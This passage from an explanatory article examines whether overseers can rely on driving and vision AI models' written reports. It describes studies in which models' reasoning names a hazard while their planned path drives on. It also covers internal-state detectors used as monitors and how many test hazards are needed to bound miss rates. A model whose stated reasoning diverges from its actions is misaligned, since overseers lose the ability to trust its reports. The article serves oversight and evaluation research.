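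An overseer can still use disagreement to decide where to look. A model can also contradict itself, for example by answering yes both to "Is the lane clear?" and to "Is something blocking the lane?" At least one answer must be wrong, so the overseer can detect the error without knowing whether the lane is clear. Gorbett and colleagues developed a check of this kind for pairs of written claims. After they corrected for a tendency to say yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers. The check cannot detect consistent errors. A model that strongly expects an empty road would probably answer that a blocked lane is clear and that nothing is blocking it, and so pass.

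### When the system also drives

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) uses images and text to control a vehicle or robot. Many driving VLAs generate a short account of the scene and the intended action, then plan a path as a series of points. A correct account does not guarantee a suitable path, so there are four possible combinations: the account can be correct or incorrect, and the path suitable or unsuitable.

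| | Suitable action | Unsuitable action |
|---|---|---|
| **Report names the hazard** | It mentions a fallen cyclist and the car brakes | It mentions the cyclist but the car drives on |
| **Report omits or misdescribes the hazard** | The car brakes but the report does not explain why | The report describes a clear road and the car drives on |

An overseer who has only the report cannot tell the two columns apart. If the cyclist is in the report, the overseer may wrongly assume that the car will stop. If the car brakes but the cyclist is not in the report, the overseer may mistake a correct response for a fault and override it.

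Foutter, Cercola and colleagues tested both reports and actions in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026). They took 66 real driving scenes from Germany and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro add one hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. The rest of the scene stayed the same, and each hazard had to follow plausibly from the previous two seconds.

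Gemini also judged the responses, using the images with and without the hazard, the model's reasoning for each, and plots comparing the two planned paths and speeds. Nobody told it what the hazard was. It scored the reasoning, the path and how consistent the two were from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a success. The reasoning got a 2 only if it correctly identified the hazard and stated a logical response. The path got a 2 only if it clearly changed in a sensible way, such as braking or steering away.

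The researchers tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and three planners of their own. They trained one of the three to match human drivers' paths and another to match reference explanations. The third also received rewards from Pinocchio, a model trained to detect inconsistencies between the image, the reasoning and the path.

| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both respond consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
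| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner trained on explanations | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained on paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, the planner trained on paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing.

For the Pinocchio planner, the percentages correspond to 12 scenes with successful reasoning, 21 with a successful path and five with consistent success. If those five are the scenes in which both succeeded, the reasoning alone succeeded in seven, the path alone in 16 and neither in 38. In that case, the path succeeded in five of the 12 scenes where the report named the hazard (42%) and in 16 of the other 54 (30%). There are too few scenes to show whether the report predicted the action at all. Foutter and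 colleagues emphasise that the Pinocchio planner did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on consistency, but this is a difference between five scenes and three.

The researchers treat the low scores as a rough indication of how models respond to unfamiliar scenes. The scores don't measure how these models would perform on real roads, because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images and the strict scoring counted a vague mention of the hazard as a failure.

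### Correct reports with unsafe actions

Larger tests also show correct reports accompanying unsafe actions. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted computer-generated pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, placing each in the car's path where the car would reach it in half a second to two seconds. When the object was a pedestrian, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, usually wrote that the car should slow or stop, but in most cases the planned path did not brake enough. Even in the most favourable case, a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's paths were unsafe.

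The reports were often wrong about stationary cars too. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that this comes from a learned expectation that vehicles ahead are moving. The argument about rare cases predicts this kind of error, because the report can mention the car but leave out what makes it dangerous.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between what a driving model wrote and what it planned. In simulation, they placed a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead of a car driven by Alpamayo 1.5 and turned the vehicle from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of the model's written accounts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance it planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. The plan depended mainly on how fast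 the car had been going.

Researchers disagree about how much a VLA's written reasoning influences its path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the reasoning of four driving models, for example by reversing the decision in it. These edits changed the models' paths much less than blanking the cameras did. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports experiments on driving models trained for the study. Removing the written reasoning barely affected their plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route affected them greatly.

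Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger influence in Alpamayo 1.5. When they inserted a sentence about a car into its reasoning on an empty simulated road, the vehicle travelled about 20 metres less in six seconds. ORION's words matched its actions more closely than Alpamayo's did, but their meaning did not seem to affect the actions. Shuffling the words of a passage that made ORION brake had almost no effect on the braking, and repeating the word "depicts" made it brake harder. A long record of reports that match actions is therefore weak evidence that the reports explain the actions.

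Alpamayo was trained on real footage, so the simulated images may have given it weaker evidence than usual and made the text more influential. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit. In Theodoridis and colleagues' real scenes, the model's own reasoning about a visible hazard made its path safer. But both Alpamayo models still collided in most cases, even when given an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

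### Hazards the system represents but does not report

A system can also represent a hazard internally without mentioning it. Suppose it turns its camera images into an internal state z, from which one component plans the action and another writes the report:

images → z → action

images → z → report

The report cannot contain more information from the images than z does, but it can contain much less. The language component learns to use whatever parts of z help it predict the descriptions in its training data. If those descriptions rarely mention fallen cables, the language component may never learn to use the part of z that represents one. Its learned prior then supplies the usual description of a clear road.

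This problem could be especially serious when developers add language to a system that already works without it. A *world model* learns to predict how a scene will develop, often as future video frames. DriveWAM and SimWAM, which Theodoridis and colleagues tested, are world models adapted to drive, and they produce no reasoning in words. To predict the next second of video, such a system may need to represent an obstacle that nobody described to it in text. Training a language component later on ordinary captions would do little to teach it to report that obstacle. This is an inference from how such systems learn, but experiments on existing driving models support parts of it.

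Cercola and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning with a simple detector they trained on the model's internal visual representation. The reasoning called for slowing or stopping in 55% of hazardous scenes, while the detector flagged 71%. Together they flagged 87%, so the detector caught about 32 of every 45 hazards that the reasoning missed. We would expect the same combined rate if their misses were independent (1 − 0.45 × 0.29 = 87%), and that independence would make the detector a better second opinion than another model with the same priors.

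The detector also flagged 11% of the scenes without a hazard, and a version trained in one simulator failed in another. Adding the written reasoning to a stronger detector raised detection by only 0.9 points but raised false alarms by 16.7 points. For an overseer with access to the model's internal states, the report may therefore be less useful than those states.

Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar gap between what a system represents and how it acts. They took ReCogDrive, a VLA that barely reacted to inserted hazards, and briefly retrained only the component that plans its path. Before retraining, reacting to a hazard raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 41.4 points afterward. The model also braked for animals, which had not appeared in the new training. Because the vision-language component was unchanged, it had probably represented the blocked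 path all along. A language component could likewise fail to use such information.

### How many hazards a test needs

With hazards in 1 of 1,000 scenes and 99% correct all-clears, a miss rate of 1% would lower the risk after an all-clear to about 1 in 99,000. Showing that a model is this reliable takes more hazards than most tests contain. If the true miss rate is m and the test hazards are independent, the probability that the model reports all n of them is

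P(no misses) = (1 − m)ⁿ

A model with a miss rate of m = 1% has about a 4.9% chance of reporting all n = 300 hazards. So if a model reports all 300, we can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. In general, the upper limit on the miss rate at this confidence level is about 3/n after n hazards without a miss, which is called the *rule of three*. If the model misses one hazard, the test needs about 475 hazards instead of about 300 to support the same 1% limit.

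If hazards appear in 1 of 10,000 clips, finding 300 hazardous clips requires about 3 million clips, or about 6,400 hours of footage at DashBench's average clip length of 7.7 seconds. People would also have to find the hazards without relying on the model under test, because a hazard that both they and the model missed would not be counted as a miss.

Even then, the limit applies only to the mix of hazards in the test. In the earlier example, a model missed 90% of the atypical hazards, but its average miss rate was still only 5%. To establish a limit for each kind of hazard, testers need about 300 examples of each. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) defines 21 kinds of road hazard, so testing them all would require about 6,300 examples. Three hundred frames of the same fallen ladder would not be enough, because they are far from independent.

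Ordinary footage may contain hardly any examples of some dangers. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, for moments when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. They found only a handful of frames, and they attribute this to human drivers usually avoiding such situations.

Testers can instead stage hazards or add them to real footage. *ExceptionDrive* edits its 21 kinds of hazard into real scenes and reviews the results for quality. Theodoridis and colleagues turned 4,273 real scenes into 51,276 edited ones by varying the object and its position. Each edited scene differs from its original only in the object and its shadow. Pairs like these could supply both rates in the formula for an all-clear, with reports on the edited scenes giving the miss rate and reports on hazard-free originals giving the rate of correct all-clears.

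Tests with synthetic hazards can mislead if models fail to recognise the hazards or react to traces of the editing. Theodoridis and colleagues checked the first problem with a standard object detector, which found 99.3% of the inserted objects. They also tested three models on 308 scenes with real stationary vehicles, changing only the input for the model's own speed. None produced a safe plan when the collision was a second or less away. At 1.5 seconds, when moderate braking would have been enough, at most 1% of plans were safe. The artificial look of inserted objects therefore does not explain these failures.

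The researchers also trained ReCogDrive on scenes where the same objects stood outside the car's path, so that it would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. Tests of reports could include such scenes as a control. A model that warns about every edited object, wherever it stands, is detecting the editing or the object and may be unable to judge the danger.

Testers could also slip staged hazards into the footage that an overseer's system processes every day, much as Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with cancer into radiologists' normal workload. This would measure how often the model misses a hazard and test whether the overseer notices. It would still cover only hazards that somebody thought to stage, and the 300-hazard limit applies to real roads only if the staged hazards are hard to report in the same ways as real ones.

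### What reports can still tell an overseer

A model with poor all-clears can still give useful alarms. For an alarm, the formula becomes

odds(hazard | alarm) = odds(hazard) × (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

If 1 in 1,000 scenes contains a hazard and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the probability of a hazard after an alarm is about 9% for a model that misses 5% of hazards. For a model that misses 90%, it is about 1%, still roughly ten times the probability before the alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning becomes worthwhile at roughly 1%. An overseer could therefore act on the second model's alarms and ignore its all-clears.

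A model whose prior strongly favours ordinary scenes needs strong visual evidence to report something unusual, so such reports should be more credible. Scenes with dramatic cues are an exception. In Choi and colleagues' study, for example, models mistook ketchup for blood. An alarm's details also deserve less trust than the alarm itself, since GPT-5 flagged nearly every event in DashBench but explained fewer than half correctly.

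Direct questions can make all-clears more informative, especially if testers have measured both rates for that exact question. "Is anything lying in the lane?" has a definite answer, whereas a general description can omit a fallen cable and still be true. Overseers can ask only about hazards they think of, so they still need an open description as well.

Reports on ordinary scenes remain useful for tasks that concern what usually happens. A city that wants to know how many buses use a junction can tolerate occasional errors about unusual vehicles. The same reports would be a poor basis for deciding that nobody needs to watch the junction, because that decision depends on the few scenes in which something goes wrong.
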